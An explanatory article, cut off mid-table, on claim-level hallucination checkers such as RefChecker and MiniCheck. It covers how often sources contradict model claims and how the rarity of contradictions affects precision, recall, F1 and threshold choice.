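# How reliably claim-level hallucination checkers detect contradicted claims

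## What does a claim-level hallucination checker do?

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that have no basis in the documents they were given or in any reliable record. A common way to find hallucinations automatically is to split an answer into single claims and have a model called the checker compare each claim with a source text, which may be one document or a set of retrieved passages. The checker labels a claim *supported* if the source text entails it, *contradicted* if the source text conflicts with it, and *neutral* otherwise. Developers use these labels to flag doubtful parts of an answer and to score retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer questions with passages fetched from a document collection.

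RefChecker, a tool from researchers at Amazon and several Chinese institutions, illustrates the whole process well because it keeps the steps separate and uses all three labels. *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts, an extractor that produces the claims and a checker that labels them.

### From an answer to a list of claims

The extractor is a language model that rewrites an answer as triplets of subject, relation and object. Suppose an answer states that the English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls first performed the song "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983. RefChecker's extractor turns this into three triplets. The first links the song to the band as its original performer, the second is (I Ran (So Far Away), released in, 1983), and the third gives the band's nationality and genre.

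The wrong year appears only in the second triplet. A checker that labelled the whole sentence would have to give a single label to the date, the band's name and its nationality. The extractor's prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is factual, because that is checked in the next step.

Studies differ on how finely to split an answer into claims. In *RefChecker*, Hu and colleagues ran six checkers on 2,100 answers with claims of four sizes. Triplets beat whole answers by about 10 points of macro-F1 (a score explained below) and sentences beat them by 5, but short free-form sub-sentences did 3.5 points worse than sentences, partly because they overlap. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a family of small checking models, reports that splitting sentences into facts was not worthwhile, because it raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered that of the best MiniCheck model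 by 1.4. This is compatible with the RefChecker results, since the facts in the MiniCheck test were free-form sentences, much like the sub-sentences that did not help RefChecker.

Extraction also loses facts and context. With GPT-4 as the extractor, RefChecker captured 88.6% of the facts in an answer, by an automatic evaluation, so roughly one fact in nine never reached the checker. Other claims lose the context that fixed their meaning. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles whose guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a system searching for evidence might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was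 accurate. Triplets leave even less room for context. Hu and colleagues themselves give the example of (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 but false in 2022.

### Comparing a claim with the source text

In an invented example, the source text reads, "The Harbour Museum opened in 1962. It holds about 4,000 ship models and is closed on Mondays." The checker would give each of three claims from a model's answer a different label.

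| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Museum opened in the 1960s. | Supported | It follows from the opening year. |
| The Harbour Museum charges for admission. | Neutral | The text contains nothing about prices. |
| The Harbour Museum is open seven days a week. | Contradicted | It cannot hold if the museum is closed on Mondays. |

When there are several retrieved passages, the checker needs an order of priority for its labels. Under RefChecker's prompt, a claim is supported if any passage supports it, contradicted if no passage supports it and at least one conflicts with it, and neutral otherwise. So if two passages disagree, a claim that matches either one counts as supported.

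The three labels come from natural language inference (NLI), an older task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs for this task. Workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, puppies running to catch a stick as the possible one, and pets sitting on a couch as the false one. This procedure made the three labels equally common, whereas contradicted claims are rare in real model output.

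Models trained on such pairs form one family of checkers. A small NLI classifier takes the source text and the claim and returns three probabilities that add up to one, for instance 0.10 for supported, 0.55 for neutral and 0.35 for contradicted. The checker usually picks the label with the highest probability, here neutral. These classifiers can read only a short text at a time, so RefChecker splits a long source text into pieces of around 200 tokens (words or parts of words), checks the claim against each piece and combines the results.

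The other family consists of large language models that receive the labels' definitions in a prompt and answer with a label. In RefChecker, the model is prompted to answer in a single word and not to use its own knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that checkers still sometimes label a neutral claim supported or contradicted because of what the model learned in training. Developers can also fine-tune a language model for the task. Hu and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, and in another variant trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states.

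Prompted models tend to be the more flexible of the two. Metropolitansky and Larson hand-labelled 80 extracted claims for whether they followed from their source sentences. An NLI classifier's results differed from their labels on 32 claims in one set-up and 12 in another, while a prompted GPT-4o's differed on five. The sample is small and tested only entailment, not contradiction. Small models are still used mostly because they are cheap. At the 2024 prices in *MiniCheck*, checking a benchmark of 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with the best MiniCheck model, at nearly the same accuracy.

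### From labels to a score

By default, RefChecker reports the share of each label in an answer, then averages those shares over all of a system's answers. If an answer has seven supported claims, two neutral and one contradicted, its shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. A user who wants a single number can count a supported claim as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1, which gives this answer an average of 0.6. A stricter rule gives the whole answer its worst label, so one contradicted claim makes the answer contradicted. This rule suits settings where any error is serious, but a single mistake by the checker can give a sound answer a bad label.

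### Contradicted does not mean false

All of these labels describe how a claim relates to the source text. Suppose the passage about the Harbour Museum comes from an old brochure, and the museum has since begun to open on Mondays. The claim that it is open seven days a week is now true, but the source text still contradicts it, so "contradicted" is the correct label.

A source can also support a false claim. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia and found one answer that credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with "various" awards for directing *Kick*. One Wikipedia passage supports this, but the passage is inaccurate, and a table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly lists one award. Min and colleagues defined their score by support from a chosen source rather than by truth in general, reasoning that sources often conflict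 and users must decide which to trust.

The claims in a RAG system's answers can be faithful to the retrieved passages much more often than they are correct. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) counted a claim as *faithful* if the retrieved passages entailed it and *correct* if a reference answer did. In the best system it tested, which used GPT-4 to write the answers, 92.9% of claims were faithful but only 62.0% were correct. Most of the difference came from claims that the model had taken from the passages but that the reference answer did not entail. Some of those claims may be true, since a reference answer can leave things out. Still, a high faithfulness score is poor evidence that an answer is right.

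### What two labels leave out

Readers should respond differently to contradicted and neutral claims. They can check a contradicted claim against the conflicting passage, which is already at hand, but they have to look elsewhere to check a neutral claim because the source text won't settle it. For a developer, a contradicted claim suggests that the model misread or overrode its passages, while a neutral one often means that the search missed a relevant document or that the model added something from memory. RefChecker's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a demo that marks factual, hallucinatory and neutral claims separately for users.

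Many widely used tools nevertheless have only two labels, supported and not supported. The automatic *FActScore* is the fraction of facts in an answer that are supported, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, computes the same fraction. RAGAS, a popular toolkit for RAG, works in much the same way. In *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a language model lists the statements in an answer and gives a Yes or No verdict on whether the retrieved passages support each one. The faithfulness score is the share of Yes verdicts. This design is still spreading. *ragR* (2026) brings it to R and reports that its automatic judgements differed from those of human annotators more on unsupported statements than on most other things.

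*MiniCheck* states that it drops the third label because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. Its training data included NLI examples marked contradiction or neutral, both relabeled "unsupported". The model gives each claim one score between 0 and 1, and the claim passes if the score exceeds 0.5. RAGChecker runs on RefChecker's software, which can separate all three labels, but Ru and colleagues defined all their metrics by whether a text entails a claim.

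Two labels, "supported" and "not supported", are enough to measure how much of an answer the source text backs up, but they don't show whether the source contradicts a claim or simply doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 "not supported" claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence directly contradicted the claim. For example, the chatbot's answer gave 2023 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia gave 2020. Another seven were "page-level contradictions", often claims that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true but didn't, such as an appearance by the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Under the three-label definitions, such a claim is usually neutral. The other ten included subjective statements and three mistakes by the annotators.

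### Counting a checker's mistakes

Researchers measure a checker by comparing its labels with those of human annotators and laying out the results in a confusion matrix. Each row holds the claims with one true label, and each column holds the claims the checker gave one label. Here is an invented example with 100 claims.

| True label | Checker: supported | Checker: neutral | Checker: contradicted | Total |
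|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 64 | 4 | 2 | 70 |
| Neutral | 5 | 11 | 4 | 20 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 18 | 12 | 100 |

The checker labelled 12 claims contradicted and was right about six, so its *precision* on that label, the share of its contradicted labels that are correct, is 6/12, or 50%. The other six are false contradictions, of which two were supported claims and four were neutral. Ten claims were actually contradicted, so the checker's *recall*, the share of true contradictions that it found, is 6/10, or 60%. The four it did not find are missed contradictions.

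*F1* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.55 for the contradicted label. This average stays close to the lower of the two, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything contradicted. F1 is 0.91 for the supported label and 0.58 for the neutral one. The average of the three is *macro-F1*, about 0.68. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is higher, at 81%, mainly because most claims are supported and the checker handles those well.

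The same table gives three more quantities. The *prevalence* of contradicted claims is 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the 90 other claims that the checker wrongly labelled contradicted, which is 6/90, or about 7%. The *contradiction rate* is the share of all claims that the checker labelled contradicted, which is 12%. A developer without human labels would see only the contradiction rate. It is close to the true 10%, even though half of the claims the checker labelled contradicted were not.

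The same checker scores much higher when the neutral and contradicted labels are merged. Thirty claims are then unsupported, and the checker flags 30 claims, 24 of them correctly, so precision and recall both rise to 80%. The seven claims on which it confused neutral with contradicted no longer count as errors. A good result on a two-label benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a checker can recognise a contradiction.

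## How often does a source contradict a model's claim?

In the worked example above, the source text contradicted one claim in ten. In real model output, human annotators have found that the source contradicts about 5% to 25% of claims. The rate depends most on whether the model's prompt included the source text. It also depends on how researchers chose the questions and what they counted as a contradiction, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

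### What RefChecker's annotators found

The most detailed figures from human annotation come from RefChecker's benchmark. Hu and colleagues asked seven models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, 300 questions, and six trained annotators labelled 10,733 triplets from the answers. A second annotator also labelled 23% of the triplets, and the two annotators agreed 95% of the time.

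The questions came in three sets of 100. For the first set, the models answered from memory, and the annotators checked the claims against a Wikipedia paragraph that was not in the prompt. For the second, the prompt included passages from the web, as in an ordinary RAG system. For the third, it included one clean text, and the models had to summarise it, extract information from it or answer a question about it.

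On average, the source text contradicted 25% of claims in the first set, 13% in the second and 6% in the third. The share of neutral claims also fell, from 55% to 13% and then 9%. The three sets differ in their questions and tasks as well as their prompts, so the source text may not explain the whole drop.

The contradiction rates are averages over answers, so an answer with one claim counts as much as an answer with twenty. Multiplying the rates by the number of triplets therefore gives only rough counts of about 440 contradicted claims with retrieved passages and 240 with clean texts.

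The questions were also unusually hard. For each set, Hu and colleagues started with 1,000 random questions and collected answers from four of the seven models. Falcon 40B, an open model, then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination, and they kept the 100 questions with the most answers it flagged. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer contradictions, but nobody can calculate the difference because the annotators labelled only the hard ones. Falcon's prompt asked whether an answer was fair according to the context, which is a looser test than contradiction, so the selection probably also favoured questions that drew neutral claims.

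Newer models may also do better. Within the benchmark, contradiction rates fell from InstructGPT to GPT-3.5 and again to GPT-4 in all three settings.

### Rates from newer systems

Human-labelled rates for the models of 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and the samples are small. *AnalysisBank* (2026) presents a method for writing financial reports with a library of expert analysis patterns, and includes a human audit of 564 claims from this method and its baselines. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, the source contradicted 4.7% of the new method's claims and 6.6% of the baselines'. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 15.3% and 5.5%. If the claims were spread evenly over these four groups, the 4.7% would represent about seven contradicted claims, so the difference between 4.7% and 6.6% could easily be chance.

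A second estimate comes from a field test of a Korean financial RAG chatbot, described in *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as faulty. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 hallucinations, of which 45 were contradictions. If the inspected answers were typical of the flagged ones, about 100 of the 2,265 answers, or 4.4%, contained a contradiction. Eleven of the 45 contradictions were labelled "inconsistency", the paper's term for a conflict with earlier turns of the conversation. Without them, the estimate drops to about 3%. The share of contradicted claims would be lower still, since most answers contain several claims.

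Legal RAG systems, some built on GPT-5, have contradiction rates in a similar range. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report that sources contradicted 0.9% to 3.5% of claims about European data protection law and 4.4% to 8.8% of claims about a national civil code. However, these figures are based on an existing benchmark's entailment labels rather than new human annotation.

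### Contradictions and additions

Other datasets show how common contradictions are relative to unsupported additions. The best known is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), built from 17,790 answers by six models from 2023. Annotators marked the exact span of text that was wrong and labelled it either a *conflict* with the source or *baseless information*, which corresponds roughly to the neutral label. In one conflict, most of 500 injured people had reached Kathmandu by road, according to the source, but the model wrote that a team had airlifted them. In one baseless addition, a customer praised a restaurant's happy hour in a review, and the model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm.

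Niu and colleagues found baseless information much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) gives counts in characters for the RAGTruth answers it analysed. In question answering, 2,349 hallucinated characters belonged to conflicts and 28,986 to baseless information, a ratio of about 1 to 12. In summaries, the counts were 6,151 and 11,840, a ratio of about 1 to 2. The ratios probably differ because a summary mostly restates its source, while an answer leaves more room for extra advice and detail. Counting characters may exaggerate how much more common baseless information is, since a conflict can be one wrong number while a baseless addition is often a whole clause.

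The original annotators probably missed some conflicts. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 cases in which a refined set of labels differs from the original. The refined labels add 3,540 spans, and 900 of these are numerical or logical inconsistencies. In one, the source reported 100 ill people (95 passengers and five crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Unsupported generalisations were the largest group of added spans, at 1,367.

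The Korean chatbot shows a similar imbalance. Besides the 45 contradictions, Cho and colleagues counted 82 answers with unverifiable content and 65 that the system gave even though its passages lacked the necessary evidence.

### An old pattern, and a deliberate exception

Contradictions were already uncommon in test data before large language models. In the 2000s, researchers competed in a series of challenges called RTE to build programs that could recognise entailment between short texts. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) reports that 72 of the 800 text pairs in the RTE3 test set (9%) were contradictions, as were between 10% and 20% of the pairs in each of five other RTE sets. About half of the pairs in each set were entailments by design, but even among the other half of RTE3, fewer than one pair in five was a contradiction.

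The definition counted two sentences as contradictory if they were extremely unlikely to both be true. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicted "John sold a boat to Sally", even though each could have sold the other a boat.

The SciHal dataset, made for a 2025 competition on detecting hallucinations in a scientific research assistant's answers, has many more contradictions. It contains 1,762 entailed, 1,111 unverifiable and 1,677 contradicted claims, according to *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025). But the organisers had a language model insert errors into 65% of the claims to balance the labels, so the 37% share of contradictions does not estimate how often the assistant contradicts its sources.

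SciHal also defines contradiction broadly. A claim counts as contradicted if it omits a critical condition or draws a faulty conclusion, for example by turning "can reduce the risk of heart disease by 30%" into "eliminates the risk". These two types make up 588 of the 1,677 contradicted claims. Under a narrower definition, annotators might label some of them neutral.

The table brings the human-labelled figures together. The percentages have different denominators.

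| Source of the labels | Unit | Contradicted | Definition of a contradiction | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, from memory | Claim | 25% (3,319 labelled) | Conflict with a Wikipedia paragraph | Hardest 100 of 1,000 questions |
| Hu and colleagues, retrieved passages | Claim | 13% (3,420 labelled) | Conflict with a passage, and no passage in support | Hardest 100 of 1,000 questions |
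| Hu and colleagues, clean text | Claim | 6% (3,994 labelled) | Conflict with the text | Hardest 100 of 1,000 questions |
| *AnalysisBank* | Claim | 4.7% to 15.3% (564 labelled in all) | Conflict with the source | Small sample of claims from financial reports |
| Cho and colleagues | Answer | 45 of 224 hallucinated answers (20%) | Conflict with the passages or earlier turns | Flagged answers from a live service |
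| Niu and colleagues, question answering | Span | 7.5% of hallucinated characters | Direct conflict or altered meaning | Random everyday questions |
| Niu and colleagues, summaries | Span | 34% of hallucinated characters | Direct conflict or altered meaning | Random and recent news articles |
| de Marneffe and colleagues, RTE3 test set | Sentence pair | 72 of 800 (9%) | Very unlikely to be true together | Test items, about half entailed |
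| Li and colleagues | Claim | 1,677 of 4,550 (37%) | Conflict, critical omission or faulty reasoning | 65% of claims altered to balance the labels |

The contradiction rates from human judgments that are most relevant to a RAG system are 13% for older models answering hard questions and roughly 5% to 15% in financial reports. With a strong model and ordinary questions, the rate is probably in the low or middle single digits of percent, though the evidence is limited.

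### Why contradictions are scarce

A source can contradict a claim only if it covers the same point and gives a different answer. Any source leaves out far more than it covers, so a detail that a model adds from memory will usually be neutral, meaning that the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

Models with a source text in the prompt also copy a lot of it. Hu and colleagues measured how many of the words and short phrases in each triplet also appeared in the source, and found that triplets with more overlap were more likely to be supported. The audit in *AnalysisBank* found a similar pattern among "novel" claims, which mostly state things that the input does not. The source contradicted 9.4% of these with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 28.6% with Qwen3-8B, about twice the rate for all claims. But most novel claims (61% to 69%) were unverifiable.

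Contradictions are also less likely because of how texts are matched with sources. Human writers usually cite a source because it supports their claim. In a RAG system, the search returns passages that match the question, and the model writes its answer from them. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 pairs of naturally occurring contradictions from news reports, Wikipedia and other collections. They concluded that such contradictions arise mainly because information changes, as when a death toll rises, or because people disagree about an event. Neither cause often makes an answer contradict the passages it was written from.

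The labelling rule can lower the count further, since RefChecker's annotators, like its checker, let one supporting passage outweigh any conflicting ones.

### What it costs to label a rare class

Natural contradictions are scarce, so collecting enough of them to measure a checker's recall takes a lot of work. With 200 claims that really are contradicted, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, and with 50 the margin is about 14 points.

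The expected number of claims to label is 200 divided by the prevalence. Li and colleagues report that annotation took an average of seven minutes per claim, which is a rough guide to the time needed.

| Prevalence | Claims to label for 200 contradicted ones | Hours at seven minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | About 1,540 | About 180 |
| 6% | About 3,330 | About 390 |
| 2% | 10,000 | About 1,170 |

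The labels would cost about $4,500, $9,700 and $29,000 at the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid their annotators. A second annotator for every claim would double these amounts. Simpler material should take less time to label than SciHal's claims, which came with scientific abstracts and needed subject experts. However, experts are likely to charge more than $25 an hour.

These are averages, so a given sample may contain fewer contradictions. At 6% prevalence, a team that wants to be 95% sure of finding at least 200 contradictions should plan to label about 3,700 claims. The number could be higher if contradictions cluster in a few answers.

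A team testing a checker on a stronger model's output has to read many more answers to find each error. In RAGTruth, annotators found hallucinations of any kind in 1,953 of the 2,965 answers by Mistral 7B but in only 406 of those by GPT-4.

To save work, annotators can label only the claims that a checker flags. This is a reasonable way to estimate precision but not recall, because the annotators never see the contradictions the checker missed.

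Another way to get enough contradicted claims is to create them deliberately, as SciHal's organisers did. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, held back 360 SciHal claims to test their checker, and 137 of these were contradicted. At a natural rate of 6%, it would take about 2,300 claims to find that many. But Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones.

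## What does rarity do to precision, recall and F1?

Precision and F1 depend on how common contradictions are in a test set as well as on how good the checker is. A checker with fixed error rates can therefore get a high F1 on a test set full of contradictions and a low F1 on ordinary model output, where contradictions are rare.

### How prevalence enters the formulas

The calculation needs three numbers: the prevalence p, the checker's recall r on contradicted claims, and its false-alarm rate f on all other claims. As shares of all claims, the checker finds pr real contradictions, misses p(1 − r) and adds (1 − p)f false ones. Its precision is therefore

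precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive this from Bayes' theorem. They point out that prevalence affects precision but not recall or the false-alarm rate. F1 equals twice the correct labels divided by the same amount plus both kinds of error, which gives

F1 = 2pr / (2pr + (1 − p)f + p(1 − r)) = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f)

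The table shows results on 10,000 claims for a hypothetical checker that finds 90% of contradictions and wrongly labels 5% of the other claims as contradicted. The first three prevalences come from RefChecker's three settings, and 2% is plausible for a strong model answering ordinary questions.

| Prevalence | Contradictions found | Contradictions missed | False contradictions | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
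| 25% | 2,250 | 250 | 375 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 13% | 1,170 | 130 | 435 | 73% | 0.81 |
| 6% | 540 | 60 | 470 | 53% | 0.67 |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% | 0.41 |

As prevalence falls from 25% to 2%, the number of real contradictions drops by more than 90%. The number of false ones changes little, because most claims are not contradicted in any of the four rows. With the same checker, the share of contradicted labels that are wrong therefore rises from 14% to almost three quarters.

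When contradictions are rare, F1 depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. At 2% prevalence, perfect recall would raise this checker's F1 only from 0.41 to 0.45, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 0.58. To restore precision to 86%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

### When the error rates change too

The table keeps r and f fixed as prevalence changes. This assumption holds if, in every set of claims, contradictions are equally hard to recognise and other claims are equally likely to cause false alarms. Medical researchers have long known that the equivalent assumption often fails for diagnostic tests, a problem they call the spectrum effect.

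*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, and reports a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. At a prevalence of 10%, those rates imply a precision of 78%. A second study, in the general population, includes more borderline cases and reports a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, which imply a precision of 50% at the same prevalence. The test looks better in the first study because the patients were easier to tell apart.

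Checkers could have the same problem. Measured recall will be too high if a test set contains deliberately inserted errors that are more blatant than natural ones. A stronger language model may also make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving contradictions that are harder to find. Recall would then fall along with prevalence, and F1 would drop further than the table shows.

With three labels, the false-alarm rate is an average over supported and neutral claims, so it depends on the mix of the two. In the invented confusion matrix earlier, the checker wrongly labelled 2 of 70 supported claims contradicted (3%) but 4 of 20 neutral claims (20%). With the label shares that Hu and colleagues found in RefChecker's benchmark, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 15% for answers from memory, where 55% of claims were neutral, 5.4% with retrieved passages and 4.5% with clean texts. Across these three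 settings, the false-alarm rate falls as contradictions become rarer, so precision drops less than it would if the rate stayed fixed.

The formulas therefore give a good first estimate of how a checker will perform at a new prevalence, but a developer still needs some labelled claims from the system in question.

### Why F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare

A checker that labels every claim contradicted has a recall and a false-alarm rate of 1. Its precision is p, the share of claims that are actually contradicted, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same score, maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive, however rare positives are.

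The baseline F1 is 0.40 when 25% of claims are contradicted, 0.23 at 13%, 0.11 at 6% and 0.04 at 2%. On SciHal, the scientific dataset in which 37% of claims are contradicted, it is 0.54. An F1 of 0.50 would be below the baseline on SciHal, but more than four times the baseline where 6% of claims are contradicted.

Subtracting the baseline does not solve the problem, because prevalence can also change which of two checkers has the higher F1. A stricter checker than the one above might find only 60% of contradictions but have a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 25% prevalence, its F1 is 0.74 and the first checker's is 0.88. At 2%, its F1 is 0.57 and the first checker's is 0.41. The two scores are equal at a prevalence of about 6.5%. Brabec and colleagues show the same reversal for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve, and warn that researchers could exploit it by picking a prevalence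 at which their own classifier scores higher. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting one number.

Such a plot needs no new labels. A developer can estimate r and f on any suitable test set and put the expected prevalence into the formulas. Another option is to report precision at an agreed standard prevalence, which *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) calls "normalized precision".

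Removing claims from the test set until it has the desired prevalence is a worse solution because it discards information. Brabec and colleagues tried this with an image classifier for agama lizards, which appeared in one of every thousand images. They raised the share to one in a hundred by deleting other images at random, and repeated this 30 times. The resulting precision-recall curves varied considerably, even though each sample still had 5,000 images. Computing the curve from the full set and adjusting it with the formula avoided this extra noise.

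### How accuracy and macro-F1 treat the rare label

Accuracy has the opposite weakness to F1, since it can stay high when a checker is useless on the rare label. At 2% prevalence, the checker with 90% recall is 95% accurate at telling whether a claim is contradicted, while a checker that never uses the contradicted label is 98% accurate.

When positives become rarer, precision and F1 can fall without any change in accuracy. In an example from *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), a classifier has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. On ten positives and ten negatives, its accuracy, precision and F1 are all 0.6. On five positives and 15 negatives, precision falls to 0.33 and F1 to 0.43, but accuracy is still 0.6.

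Macro-F1 gives each of the three labels a third of the weight, which keeps the common labels from dominating the score. It also means that a few rare examples can decide which checker ranks first on a leaderboard. In the earlier confusion matrix, the ten contradicted claims count as much as the 70 supported ones. Suppose the checker correctly labelled two more contradicted claims, both of which it had called neutral. Accuracy would rise from 81% to 83% and macro-F1 from 0.68 to 0.73. If it instead corrected two supported claims that it had called neutral, accuracy would rise by the same amount, but macro-F1 would reach only 0.70.

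Equal weights may favour rare labels even more than they seem to. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels, one that applies to half of all items and one that applies to a tenth. Without any information, a classifier can get an F1 of 0.67 on the first and 0.18 on the second, an average of 0.42. Because the rare label has more room for improvement, perfect predictions on it would raise the average to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for perfect predictions on the common label.

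Macro-F1 also has two definitions. The usual one, used here, averages the F1 scores of the labels. The other averages precision and recall over the labels, then computes F1 from those two averages. Opitz (2024) notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the results can differ by as much as 0.5, and quotes a team that discovered too late that a competition's organisers were using the other formula. In the 42 overview papers from language-processing competitions that Opitz examined, macro-F1 was the most common measure. Fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure, and only about one in nine gave a sensible reason for choosing it.

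### How much a few contradictions can tell

Rare labels also make scores uncertain. If a test set contains 30 contradicted claims and the checker finds 24, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. A checker that misses a third of all contradictions or one that misses an eighth could easily get this result.

That interval comes from Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The textbook method, based on a normal approximation, gives 66% to 94%, and it does worse near 0% or 100%. If the checker found all 30 contradictions, the textbook interval would shrink to a single point at 100%, while Wilson's would run from 89% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the methods on simulated data and found that the textbook intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true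 value only 92.5% of the time.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data many times, also did poorly in those simulations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against it for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for evaluations with fewer than 15.

F1 needs its own interval because it is not a simple average. Suppose 30 of 500 claims are contradicted, a prevalence of 6%, and a checker finds 24 of them but wrongly flags 24 others. Precision is 50% and F1 is 0.62. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives F1 a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.73. With an interval that wide, a lead of 0.05 over another checker would mean little unless the two had been compared claim by claim on the same data.

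These intervals treat the claims as independent, but several claims usually come from the same answer. If a checker misreads one passage, it may get all the claims about that passage wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped in this way, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size. The intervals above are therefore probably too narrow.

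At 2% prevalence, precision depends on a very small false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure. If a checker wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 non-contradicted claims, its measured false-alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. At 60% recall, precision could then be anywhere from 40% to 69%.

### Where to set the threshold

Some checkers return a probability for each label, so developers can choose how high the probability of contradiction must be before the checker flags a claim. A lower threshold finds more contradictions but causes more false alarms. A checker's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the claims it gives a 0.3 probability of contradiction are contradicted. In their 2014 paper, Lipton and colleagues found that when the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the checker can reach, so it is never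 above 0.5.

Prevalence changes this threshold, raising or lowering it depending on whether the checker is recalibrated. The table uses a hypothetical checker whose scores for contradicted claims and for all other claims form two bell curves of equal width. At one threshold, it has the 90% recall and 5% false-alarm rate from the first example.

| Prevalence | Best F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Threshold after recalibration | Threshold on the scale calibrated at 25% |
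|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.88 | 88% | 3.9% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 13% | 0.83 | 82% | 2.3% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 6% | 0.77 | 75% | 1.2% | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 2% | 0.68 | 64% | 0.5% | 0.34 | 0.89 |

As contradictions become rarer, the checker needs stronger evidence to justify a flag, so the threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.89 on the old probability scale. Recalibrating to the new prevalence lowers every probability, so on the new scale the threshold becomes 0.34, half of 0.68.

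At 2% prevalence, tuning the threshold for F1 raises F1 from 0.41 to 0.68 without changing the underlying model. But recall drops from 90% to 64%, so the checker misses more than a third of contradictions. Someone who uses it to catch dangerous errors may prefer the original threshold, despite its lower F1.

The F1 rule can also make a model assign rare labels far too often when it cannot recognise them. Lipton and colleagues built a system that assigned subject terms to biomedical articles and set each term's threshold to maximise macro-F1. The system assigned some very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. A checker that gives each claim one of three labels is less likely to overuse a label this much, because labelling a claim contradicted rules out the other two labels.

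Tuning a threshold on a small sample can also inflate its F1, because the threshold that scores highest may do so partly by luck. Testing it on a separate set of claims avoids this, but when contradictions are rare, developers have to label many more claims to build that set. Checkers that return only a single word have no threshold to tune, unless developers can read the probabilities behind the word.

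### What other measures hide

The next table compares the two checkers from earlier on five measures. The "sensitive" checker has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the "strict" one has 60% and 1%.

| Measure | Sensitive, 25% prevalence | Strict, 25% prevalence | Sensitive, 2% prevalence | Strict, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86% | 95% | 27% | 55% |
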